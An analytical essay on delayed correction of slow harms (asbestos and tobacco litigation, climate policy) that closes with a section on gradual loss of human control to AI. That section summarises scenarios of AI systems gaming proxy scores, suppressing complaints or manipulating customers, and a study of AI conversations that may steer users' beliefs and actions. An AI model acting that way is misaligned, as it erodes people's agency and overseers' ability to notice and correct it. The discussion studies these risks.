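The claimants' share comes to about $41,000 each. Workers' compensation and similar schemes deliver money at much lower cost, so critics have a strong case that the courts wasted a lot of it. But such a scheme needs someone who has already agreed to pay. The lawyers who brought the first cases risked their own money to establish that the manufacturers were liable at all.

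Critics also objected that most claimants did not have cancer. By the late 1990s more than 90% of new claims were for other conditions, and the available evidence suggests that most of these claimants could still carry out their daily activities. Their claims left less money for people who were dying, because non-cancer claims received 65% of the compensation over a decade, as EHS Today's *Cost of Asbestos Claims Now Tops $54 Billion* reports from an earlier RAND study.

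The claimants' lawyers replied that scarred lungs are legally an injury and that some of these people would get worse. In most states, a worker whose X-ray showed scarring also had to sue soon or lose the right, and the traditional rule allowed only one suit, even if cancer developed later. Many states now allow a second suit for cancer. Some courts keep an inactive list, where people without symptoms can hold their place without being paid. These changes address the complaint better than barring such claims would, although people on an inactive list get no money for medical check-ups.

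Some claims were false or at least very doubtful. Joseph Gitlin and colleagues (2004) asked independent specialists to reread 492 X-rays from asbestos cases. Doctors hired by the claimants' lawyers had reported abnormalities in 96% of them, but the specialists found abnormalities in under 5%. Shelley, Cohn and Arnold (2008), writing from the defendants' side, describe an Ohio case in which a man's lawyers gave several trusts contradictory accounts of where he had been exposed to asbestos. In 2014 a bankruptcy judge, George Hodges, allowed a full examination of 15 claims against Garlock, a maker of gaskets. In every one, the claimant or the lawyers had withheld evidence of exposure to other companies' products. Hodges set Garlock's liability at $125 million, although claimants' representatives had asked for at least $1 billion.

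GAO interviewed officials from 11 trusts, and none of those who had audited their claims reported finding fraud. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform said GAO had confirmed that the trusts worked under "a shroud of secrecy". The trial lawyers' association, in *GAO Deals Major Blow to Asbestos Manufacturers* (2011), welcomed the same report as proof that the trusts were transparent. Each trust checks a claim against its own criteria, so an audit by one trust could easily miss a contradictory claim made to another. But a worker who handled several companies' products can honestly claim from several trusts. The Garlock cases prove that lawyers withheld evidence, but they were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happened.

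Lawyers filed 4,244 asbestos cases in 2025, the most since 2017, largely because of claims that talcum powder contained asbestos (figures from a consulting firm, reported in Legal Newsline, 2026).

### Why smokers lost for forty years

Smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954 and filed about 800 cases over the next forty years. The companies paid no damages in any of them. In the early suits, they denied that smoking caused cancer or said they could not have known that it did. Later they argued that everyone knew the risks and that smokers had chosen to take them. These defenses were hard to reconcile, but a company rarely had to make both to the same jury.

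The law was more lenient toward cigarettes than toward asbestos insulation. Wisdom based his ruling on a widely used summary of tort law, under which a seller is liable for an "unreasonably dangerous" product. A comment in that summary says that good tobacco is not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking may be harmful.

The cigarette companies also refused to settle, so each smoker's lawyer had to pay for years of motions and expert witnesses. In 1988 a lawyer for R. J. Reynolds wrote that the industry had won by making the other side spend all its money. Asbestos companies, by contrast, had made mass litigation cheap by settling claims in bulk.

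Rose Cipollone came closest to winning. She had started smoking at 16, sued in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. In 1988 a jury decided that she was 80% responsible for her illness and gave her estate nothing, but awarded her husband $400,000. An appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court allowed some claims, such as fraud, to proceed, but ruled that the federal labelling law barred claims that the companies should have put stronger warnings in advertisements and on packets after 1969. The family then dropped the case. The mild warning that Congress chose in 1965 thus helped the companies in court, first as proof that smokers knew the risk and later, after Congress revised the law, as protection against some claims.

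### The states sue

In May 1994 Mississippi sued the cigarette companies for the cost of treating smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Because the plaintiff was the state rather than a smoker, the companies could not tell a jury that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke and accepted the risk.

A state could also use statistics in a way that one smoker could not. Suppose it paid $10,000 to treat each of the 1,000 smokers with heart disease in the earlier example. It could not identify the 410 who were ill because they smoked, but it could still estimate that treating them cost $4.1 million. A 1994 Florida law expressly allowed this kind of proof.

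The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued that the states had not lost money, because smokers pay cigarette taxes and many die before they need pensions or nursing homes. This is a serious objection as accounting, but it leaves out the value of the lost years to the smokers, and few companies would want to tell a jury that their product saved money by killing customers early. The states' legal theory was also untested, and courts dismissed similar suits by union health funds because the funds' losses were too indirect, so both sides had reason to settle.

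Internal documents weakened the tobacco companies' position. In April 1994 the heads of seven companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The next month Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco, received a box of about 4,000 pages from Brown & Williamson's files, which a paralegal named Merrell Williams had copied. In one document, from 1963, the company's top lawyer wrote that it was in the business of selling "an addictive drug". Minnesota then used discovery to obtain about 35 million pages from the industry, and refused to settle in 1998 unless the public could read them. Most of what historians know about the industry's campaign to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking comes from these files.

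### The 1998 settlement

Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately, for about $40 billion over 25 years. On 23 November 1998 the other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest companies. Its main terms were:

- The companies would pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and continue paying after that, with adjustments for inflation and for the number of cigarettes sold.
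- They would stop using billboards, cartoon characters and branded clothing, and would not aim advertising at young people.
- They would close the Tobacco Institute and the research council that had grown out of the 1954 Frank Statement, and put their documents online.
- They would pay for a new foundation to discourage smoking.
- The states would drop their claims for medical costs, but individual smokers could still sue.

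The companies raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack that day. Americans smoked about 435 billion cigarettes in 1999, or 21.8 billion packs, so the increase was worth about $9.8 billion a year. The settlements with all fifty states came to $246 billion over 25 years, which is also about $9.8 billion a year. Smokers therefore paid for the settlement, which worked more like a new cigarette tax than a fine for past conduct.

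As a tax, the settlement reduced smoking somewhat. Economists commonly find that a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes cuts consumption by about 4%. The price increase was roughly 20% of the retail price, which implies a fall of about 8%, and consumption fell by 6.5% in 1999. The share of high school students who smoked dropped from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003, though state tax increases and the new foundation's advertising also contributed to that drop.

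The agreement did not require states to spend the money on reducing smoking. Congress's auditors reported that from 2000 to 2005 states put about 30% of it into health care, 23% into closing budget gaps and 3.5% into tobacco control. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids calculated that in the 2024 budget year states would spend less than 3% of their income from the settlement and tobacco taxes on preventing smoking and helping people quit.

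Because the payments fall when cigarette sales fall, the states gained a financial stake in the companies' survival. Some states also sold bonds backed by future payments. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes, and required a $12 billion bond before it could appeal. The company warned that it might go bankrupt and miss its next payment to the states. More than thirty state attorneys general then asked the court to reduce the bond.

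The stake seems to have influenced how states treated a threat to the companies more than how they treated smoking. States still discouraged smoking. They already depended on cigarette taxes before 1998, and nearly all of them raised those taxes afterwards.

### How late the suits came, and whom they missed

The *Borel* ruling came 75 years after Lucy Deane's warning about asbestos, and the tobacco settlement came 59 years after Franz Müller's study of lung cancer patients. American asbestos use began to fall after 1973, the year of the ruling, so the many claims that followed may well have sped up the decline. But exposure in Britain also fell quickly in the 1970s, with far fewer lawsuits.

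Lawsuits do less to deter other companies when the harm takes decades to appear. At an interest rate of 7%, a firm that expects to pay $1 million in forty years needs to set aside only about $67,000 today, and the managers responsible will probably have retired by then. RAND adds that the asbestos suits eventually reached firms that had played only a small part in workers' exposure. A business that expects to pay no matter how it behaves has less reason to be careful.

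Many victims received nothing. Insulators who died before the 1970s had little chance of winning a lawsuit, and the 1998 tobacco settlement paid states, not people with lung cancer. The settlement's advertising limits did not apply abroad, where the same companies or their affiliates sold most of their cigarettes. Some smokers did better later. In 2006 Florida's highest court threw out a $145 billion award to the state's smokers as a group, but let thousands of them sue individually and rely on the jury's finding that the companies had hidden the dangers.

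### What the courts uncovered

The US Justice Department sued the cigarette companies in 1999 under a racketeering law that Congress had written mainly to fight organized crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public about disease, addiction and second-hand smoke. The government had sought $280 billion of the companies' past profits, but an appeals court had already decided that the law allowed only measures to prevent future violations. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections, but they appealed and then argued over the wording, and the first corrections didn't appear in newspapers and on television until November 2017.

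Light cigarettes are the clearest example of what discovery could add to regulation. From 1967 the Federal Trade Commission measured tar and nicotine with a machine that puffed every brand the same way. Light brands had low readings, partly because tiny holes in the filter diluted the smoke. Kessler found from internal documents that the companies had long known that people do not smoke the way the machine does. Smokers of light brands inhale more deeply, take more puffs or cover the holes with their fingers, so they take in about as much tar and nicotine as they would from regular cigarettes. The commission knew its test was imperfect, but it did not have the companies' research on how people smoked, and it endorsed the method until 2008.

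The FDA tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, relying partly on documents about how companies controlled nicotine. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given the agency that power. Congress granted it in 2009, in a law that cites Judge Kessler's findings and bans the word "light" on cigarette packets unless the agency approves it.

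## Climate change: a harm known for decades and only partly corrected

Efforts to correct climate change have had advantages that efforts against most slow harms lack. Scientists measured its cause early and assessed the evidence repeatedly, governments signed a treaty in 1992, and disasters have kept the subject in the news. Yet carbon dioxide emissions are at a record high. This makes climate change a good test of how far evidence, assessments and disasters can lead to correction when the harmful product is expensive to replace.

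### From Arrhenius to the Charney report

Carbon dioxide absorbs some of the heat that the Earth's surface gives off. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the amount in the air would warm the planet by about 5 to 6°C, an estimate he later lowered to about 4°C. He thought the change would take many centuries and would be welcome in Sweden, so his work does not count as an early warning.

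Charles David Keeling, an American chemist, began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, when the air contained about 315 parts per million. Within a few years he could see that the level was rising steadily, apart from the yearly rise and fall caused by plant growth. Budget cuts interrupted the record for a few months in 1964. The concentration will average 427.7 parts per million in 2026, 54% above its pre-industrial level, according to Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*.

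In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences asked a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney to estimate climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Two groups of climate modellers had given the panel results of about 2°C and about 4°C. The panel allowed half a degree for error at each end, which gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C and a best estimate of 3°C.

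Each doubling adds about the same amount of warming, so if S is the sensitivity, C the present concentration and C₀ the pre-industrial one, then

eventual warming = S × log₂(C / C₀).

With S at 3°C and C / C₀ at 1.54, the result is about 1.9°C. The world has warmed by only about 1.4°C so far, partly because the oceans heat up slowly and partly because air pollution particles reflect sunlight. Other greenhouse gases add to the warming. Charney's panel expected the oceans to delay the warming by decades. In the foreword to its report, the meteorologist Verner Suomi wrote that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

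In 2013 the UN's climate panel still gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2021 it narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C, as in 1979. Forty-two years of research had mostly ruled out the mildest outcomes. A government that put off a decision in 1979 to wait for a better estimate would have had the same central figure in 2021 and a stronger reason to act.

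### Why emissions kept rising

Coal, oil and gas still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. People use them to heat homes, make steel and fertilizer, and move nearly everything. A power station or steelworks can run for forty years. Fossil fuels are far more entrenched than asbestos or leaded gasoline were.

The costs of cutting emissions also come decades before most of the benefits. In 2006 the British economist Nicholas Stern discounted future damage at about 1.4% a year. The American economist William Nordhaus preferred a rate close to what investors earn, around 5%. For damage of $1 trillion a century from now, the two rates give

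$1 trillion / 1.014¹⁰⁰ ≈ $250 billion and $1 trillion / 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ $8 billion.

By Stern's figures, it is worth spending about thirty times as much today to prevent the same damage. Both economists wanted a price on carbon emissions but disagreed about how high it should be, and atmospheric measurements could not settle that disagreement.

Carbon dioxide also accumulates. Much of what a car emits stays in the air for centuries, whereas the lead in people's blood fell within a few years of refiners taking lead out of gasoline. Five more years of emissions at the present rate would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Even if the world halved its emissions, temperatures would therefore still rise by about 0.1°C a decade. They would stop rising only when emissions, minus any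 carbon dioxide that people remove from the air, fell to around zero.

Countries also face the problem that Mancur Olson described for individuals. Suppose ten identical countries can each cut a tonne of emissions for $50, and each tonne avoided prevents $200 of damage, shared equally among them. A country that acts alone spends $50 to avoid $20 of damage to itself. If all ten act, each avoids $200 of damage for the same $50. But whatever the others do, each country is $30 better off if it doesn't cut its own tonne.

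In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries without new commitments from developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted five months later, was such a treaty, and the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted almost every country by letting each government choose its own target.

Oil companies exaggerated the scientific uncertainty, which made delay easier to defend, especially in the United States. But this cannot fully explain the delay, because China's leaders seldom disputed the basic science and the country's fossil-fuel emissions have still grown roughly fivefold since 1990.

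Governments have mostly responded to disasters by dealing with the immediate danger. A heat wave in August 2003 killed about 15,000 people in France. The government then set up heat warnings and plans for checking on elderly people, and during another heat wave in 2006 about 4,400 fewer people died than researchers had expected from the temperatures. These measures were quick and useful, but they did nothing about the cause of the warming.

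### Why ozone was easier

The Montreal Protocol is the obvious model for a climate treaty, but the two problems differ in ways that mattered to the negotiators.

| | CFCs in 1987 | Greenhouse gases in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | About twenty chemical companies, with DuPont making around a quarter of the world total | Thousands of coal, oil and gas producers, many of them state-owned, as well as farmers and loggers |
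| Substitutes | Expected for most uses in about five years | Too expensive for most uses |
| US benefit from acting alone | About $1.4 trillion, at a cost of $21 billion | Close to zero, at a cost of $325 billion |
| Penalty for staying out | No trade in CFCs with members | None |
| Tightening the limits | Two-thirds vote | Consensus, and each country must also ratify |

The climate estimates come from a 2007 comparison by Cass Sunstein, who took them from a model that Nordhaus had helped to build. The model estimated that the United States would have gained only $12 billion in benefits even if every country had complied with Kyoto. That figure now looks much too low. In 2023 the EPA estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage worldwide, and the United States was then emitting roughly five billion tonnes a year. The model also left out the years of life Americans would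 gain from cleaner air if power stations burned less coal, a benefit that doesn't depend on what other countries do.

Some governments have started to copy the trade rule. Since January 2026 the European Union has charged importers for the emissions from making steel, cement and a few other products. The charge reduces what foreign producers gain from weak climate rules at home, but many developing countries regard it as unfair.

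The number of producers probably mattered less than the lack of substitutes for fossil fuels. Millions of businesses and households used CFCs too, and most switched without much protest once other refrigerants were available at a tolerable price.

### How solar power became cheap

The average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell from about 42 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to about 4 cents in 2024, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. The cost of onshore wind power fell from about 11 cents to 3. The research firm BloombergNEF found that lithium-ion battery packs cost about $108 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2025, more than 90% less than in 2010.

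Solar panel prices have fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total capacity ever installed. After n doublings, the price is

starting price × 0.8ⁿ.

World solar capacity doubled nearly eleven times between 2000 and 2024, which implies a fall in panel prices of about 91%, and the actual fall was larger. The pattern does not prove that installing panels made them cheaper, since low prices also lead people to install more. But manufacturers did learn to cut thinner silicon wafers and run bigger factories, and they needed customers to do it.

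Governments subsidized the early buyers of solar panels. Japan began subsidizing rooftop panels in 1994. A German law of 2000 guaranteed owners about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour of solar electricity for twenty years. This was several times the market price, and electricity users paid the difference on their bills. Chinese companies then built huge factories to serve the German market, with help from local governments and state banks. In *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019), Gregory Nemet attributes the fall in price to a succession of countries, none of which had planned the whole sequence.

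These subsidies were an expensive way to cut Germany's own emissions, and most German panel makers later went bankrupt. The subsidies did far more for the climate by lowering the price of solar power for everyone else. A country that helps make solar power cheaper than coal gives other countries a selfish reason to switch, which it can't do just by cutting its own emissions.

Carbon prices have also helped. By 2024, emissions from the power stations and factories in the European Union's carbon market were about half their 2005 level, though cheap renewables caused part of the drop.

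Solar power fades in the evening, just as people come home and turn on the lights, though cheaper batteries are easing this problem. Solar power alone cannot eliminate emissions from cement or long flights, and low-carbon methods for these and for much of the steel industry still cost considerably more than the old ones.

### Emissions and projections in 2026

The Global Carbon Budget, an annual study by an international group of scientists, projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. The change could range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise (Enerdata, *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions*, 2026). Part of the fall is probably temporary, because the conflict in Iran disrupted oil supplies. Fires and forest loss in Southeast Asia raised emissions, so the total is projected to reach 43.3 billion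 tonnes, more than in any earlier year.

However, growth in total carbon dioxide emissions has slowed, from 1.7% a year in the previous decade to 0.3% a year over the past decade. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now cover about two-thirds of the yearly increase in the world's energy demand. They would have to cover all of it before fossil fuel use could start a lasting decline.

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, UNEP projected just below 4°C of warming by 2100 under existing policies, according to IISD, a research institute. UNEP's October 2026 projection was 2.8°C, or 2.6°C if countries keep their latest promises, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). A separate UNEP report a month earlier projected roughly 2.6°C under current policies (Carrier Management, 2026), so differences of a tenth or two of a degree mean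 little.

Projected warming fell by 0.3°C between the 2024 and 2025 reports, but Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* attributes a third of that drop to a change in method. The projections are also central estimates. If climate sensitivity is 4°C instead of 3°C and warming rises in proportion, a projection of 2.8°C becomes about 3.7°C.

### Policies that governments have undone

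In 2009 the EPA formally found that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health, which gave it a legal basis for limiting those emissions. On 12 February 2026 the agency rescinded that finding. Massachusetts, California and other states challenged the decision the next month, and the case was still pending on 19 November, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026). A separate lawsuit contests the partial repeal of carbon limits for power plants. In July 2025 Congress had also cut short tax credits for wind power, solar power and electric cars.

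The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021, and left again in January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered the government to withdraw from the UN's climate panel and the 1992 climate treaty. Leaving the treaty takes a year from formal notice, so in December 2026 the United States is still legally a member.

These reversals have so far had less effect on emissions than on policy. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimates that the American exit from Paris will add about 0.1°C to projected warming. Global Carbon Budget projects that American emissions will fall by 1.3% in 2026, mainly because power stations are burning less coal after a year of unusually high use. A new administration can withdraw regulations and slow the use of solar panels in the United States, but it cannot reverse the worldwide fall in their price. Cars and power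 stations built under weaker rules will still go on emitting for years.

The latest UN climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026, two days late and without an overall agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the final text because it lacked clear language on reducing fossil fuels. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU and says many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weak promises of funding. Governments settled 36 smaller items but postponed a discussion of how the talks make decisions, which still require consensus. About 80 countries separately backed a target of getting 35% of the energy they use from electricity by 2035.

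International law has moved in the opposite direction. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, advised unanimously that governments have a legal duty to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions. A country cannot escape this duty entirely by withdrawing from treaties, because treaties are not its only source. A government that breaks the duty may have to stop the harmful conduct and pay compensation. The opinion is not binding, and a country seeking compensation would still have to show that a particular government's failure caused its losses. American communities face a similar difficulty when they sue oil companies, and the US Supreme Court is considering whether federal law prevents Colorado communities from suing for climate damage at all.

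### Failure or slow success?

People have released more than half of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since 1990, the year of the UN climate panel's first assessment. By that measure, the response has failed. UNEP's figures show that delay has made the task harder. In 2019, the world could have kept warming to about 1.5°C by cutting emissions 5.0% a year until 2030. Now it would need to cut them 5.7% a year until 2035, and warming would still peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C before falling.

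The response to climate change could be called a slow success because the most dangerous outcomes have become less likely. Ten years ago, researchers often studied a future in which coal use kept growing and the world warmed by more than 4°C by 2100, but few now expect it. UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a "pivotal" role in lowering the projections, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*. Some of that credit belongs to German electricity customers and Chinese factories, whose contributions began before the agreement was reached in 2015, and some of the old projections may have overestimated coal demand.

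Katz-Rosene (2026), in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*, adds that emissions are running above even the "High" path in the newest set of scenarios. A few years of data cannot show which path the world will follow, since the paths diverge mainly later in the century. But the success so far consists largely of lower forecasts. By UNEP's rule of thumb, lowering the projection from nearly 4°C to 2.8°C means avoiding over 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about fifty years of present emissions. Most of those tonnes would be emitted in future decades, and later governments could still allow them.

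Getting back to 1.5°C by 2100 would also require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, more than seven years' worth of current emissions. People already remove some by planting forests, though deforestation releases more. Machines and other new methods remove less in a year than burning fossil fuels emits worldwide in thirty minutes.

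## How gradual loss of control to AI compares with these cases

Some AI researchers fear that people will hand decisions to AI systems step by step until they can no longer steer their economies, cultures or governments. This would be much harder to track than the main cause of climate change, which Charles David Keeling measured with instruments on one mountain. Such a loss of control has not happened, so any comparison with lead or asbestos is between a predicted harm and documented ones.

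### Three accounts of the harm

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* starts with how engineers improve an AI system. They let it try many actions and keep whatever scores well, which favours goals that are easy to score. Reported crimes, for example, are much easier to count than actual ones. In his scenario, people at first notice when a score stops reflecting what they want, and they fix it. Later the systems become too complex to fix without more of the same trial and error. Police software might then reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies might raise profits mainly by manipulating customers. People would still get richer for a while, and informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone off course.

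*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and firms need workers, who then spend their wages. A government that treats these people too badly loses money or obedience. If AI did the work, the need for them would disappear, even if elections continued. The nearest existing example is a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and tends to answer less to its citizens. The parallel is imperfect, since Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, though it had strong institutions before it found the oil and kept taxing its citizens afterward.

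Some obvious remedies could make this worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the government for money, whereas now the government depends on citizens for tax revenue.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how harms from manipulation, surveillance, job losses and security breaches accumulate. Each is limited, but together they weaken institutions until a modest shock causes a collapse. She does not estimate how much damage it would take. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, by contrast, institutions may run smoothly to the end while serving people less and less.

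### What researchers would need to measure

| Question | A case with a good answer | Gradual loss of control to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a baseline? | Lead in old Greenland snow | Some economic statistics, but no long record of who makes decisions |
| Can anyone measure exposure? | Lead in blood and teeth | Companies can count users, but not the decisions people hand over |
| Is there an unexposed group? | Non-smokers | Firms and countries that adopt AI late |
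| How long is the latency? | Months, for thalidomide | Unknown |
| Is there an identifiable producer? | About twenty makers of CFCs | Yes for the models, but many others decide how to use them |
| Is there a substitute? | Hand pumps for spray cans | Human work, or AI that only advises, often at a higher cost |
| Is there a way back? | Blood lead fell within a few years | Only while people keep the skills and authority to take over |

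Existing statistics could hide the harm. Suppose people direct 90% of an economy that produces 100 units of goods a year. The economy then grows tenfold, but people direct only 20% of it and AI systems direct the rest. People now direct 200 units instead of 90, so income surveys would show a great improvement even though their share of control fell by more than three-quarters.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose new measures, such as AI's share of national income and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make. They also suggest tracking the complexity of laws as a proxy for whether people can understand them. They admit that researchers lack an outside reference point for many of these systems. Any trend in legal complexity would also need careful interpretation, because laws were growing longer well before AI.

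Responsibility is harder to assign than it was for cigarettes. If a bank lets an AI system refuse loans, the developer, the bank and the regulator that allowed it have all contributed to the outcome. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, participants disagreed about who is responsible for the loss of human agency. One held users primarily responsible, and another blamed the developers of general-purpose AI because they decide how much autonomy the design leaves to people.

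The last row of the table matters most. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of regaining it. A tax office that replaces its clerks with software can reverse the decision if trained clerks are still available, they can read the records, and someone has the legal power to switch the software off. All three conditions can lapse while the service works well. If training new clerks takes ten years, the office will depend on the software for ten years after it decides to go back to clerks, which is a kind of committed harm.

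### Attempts to measure lost influence

The most extensive evidence so far comes from individual conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

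Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. A low rate can still affect many people. At one in a thousand, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 100,000 such conversations daily. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, chose the emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before replying. Users seemed to send the messages almost unchanged. Some people who sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

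Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why, and the mix of people who send ratings may have changed. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average. Developers train models partly on what users prefer, so a harm that people enjoy at the time could become more common.

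Anthropic published results that were partly unfavourable to its own product, which the lead industry rarely did. But the company holds the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, so outsiders cannot repeat the study without its help. The study also examined chats individually, and a country could lose control of its institutions without any chatbot misleading a user.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants support human agency, for example by asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. It reports low to moderate support, with large differences between developers. The method resembles the Federal Trade Commission's smoking machine, which tested every brand the same way but did not show how people smoked. *HumanAgencyBench* suggests randomized trials as a next step. Researchers could give some volunteers an assistant that encourages them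 to think for themselves and compare them with the other volunteers a year later. Such a trial was never possible with cigarettes.

A more theoretical approach uses each person's own past as the baseline. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which models a person who takes advice from an AI system, the loss at time t is

what the person could have attained at the start − what the actual course of events attains.

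This removes the need for an unexposed group, but outside a mathematical model nobody can observe what a person could have attained.

None of these methods measures institutions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice a subtle loss of control over military systems until they have given up their authority. It suggests longitudinal studies, which observe the same subjects repeatedly over years. Such studies would have to begin soon, while some organizations still use little AI.

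### How much time there might be

Lead, cigarettes, asbestos and climate change each took between 26 and 48 years to get from the early warning to a first restriction. Whether that would be too slow for AI depends on how quickly people hand over decisions. Suppose AI systems make a share s of a country's important decisions today, the share doubles every d years, and people can no longer reverse the change once it reaches c. The time left is

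d × log₂(c / s).

If s is 1% and c is 64%, the share has to double six times. Doubling every two years leaves 12 years for a correction, and doubling every eight years leaves 48. A correction that took 33 years, as the first asbestos rules did, would come 21 years too late in the faster case but in time in the slower one. Nobody has measured s, c or the doubling time.

AI use has spread fast, but the number of users is weak evidence of how much control people have given up. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025, about three years after its release. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe, however, has not given up control of anything important.

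*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a gradual loss of control to AI. In the simulation, institutions passed the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some common safeguards. It assumes that AI systems more capable than today's are already allocating resources, and that institutions respond by excluding people. The results follow largely from those assumptions, so they are weak evidence of how long the process would take in reality.

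Fast product cycles also make AI's effects hard to study. Developers now replace their leading models within months, so a five-year study of users will cover models that are long out of date by the time it is finished. A developer can then say that its new models are different, as asbestos managers said of their cleaner factories.

### The optimists' case

The cartoonist Scott Adams proposed a "law" that people always find a way to avoid a slow disaster they can see coming. A reader quoted it in the discussion of Stefan Schubert's *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). Adams's examples include the famine that Thomas Malthus feared, nuclear war and the exhaustion of oil. The response to CFCs fits his view fairly well, but the law is false as stated, because cigarettes have killed tens of millions of people since strong evidence of their harm appeared in 1950.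 We can't tell how often he is right from cases chosen because correction came late.

Schubert's own claim is more modest and more convincing. He argues that forecasters tend to underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a disaster, partly because extending a trend is easier than predicting the response to it. A frightening forecast can even defeat itself by making people act. Schubert also lists conditions in which people do fail to act:

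- The disaster arrives too fast.
- It is hard to observe.
- It seems less pressing than other problems.
- The people who must act are in conflict, or each leaves the work to others.
- The problem is technically harder than they expected.

Gradual loss of control fits at least the middle three. Christiano expects countries that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily, which gives each a reason to let others slow down first.

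Another objection is that people abandon proxies that plainly fail. In the early 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig used a computer to choose a diet that would make him feel full on few calories. It recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. After Dantzig ruled out vinegar, it suggested 200 bouillon cubes a day, and he soon gave up and followed a common-sense diet. People have since handed many calculations over to computers without forgetting what they wanted from them.

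Dantzig could see that the answer was absurd before he acted on it, but the proxies that did lasting damage in the historical cases looked like successes. Light cigarettes had low tar readings for about forty years, and it took a lawsuit to expose the readings as misleading. Patients' pain scores improved while addiction grew. Christiano's examples, such as falling complaints and rising profits, would also look like successes.

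In *AI as Normal Technology*, a summary of his work with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. He thinks preparation for catastrophic risks is on track, though there is work to do. One reason to expect slow change is that organizations adapt slowly. Factories, for example, took about forty years to reorganize around electric motors. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that a change can be slow and still be unlike any earlier one.

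Past cases only partly support the idea that slow diffusion makes harms easier to correct. Leaded gasoline and asbestos spread over decades, which gave them time to become entrenched. But uneven adoption gives researchers groups to compare. They could estimate OxyContin's effect because five states had made it awkward to prescribe. If some courts or hospitals adopt AI ten years before others, researchers can learn a good deal, provided they start collecting data before the late adopters catch up.

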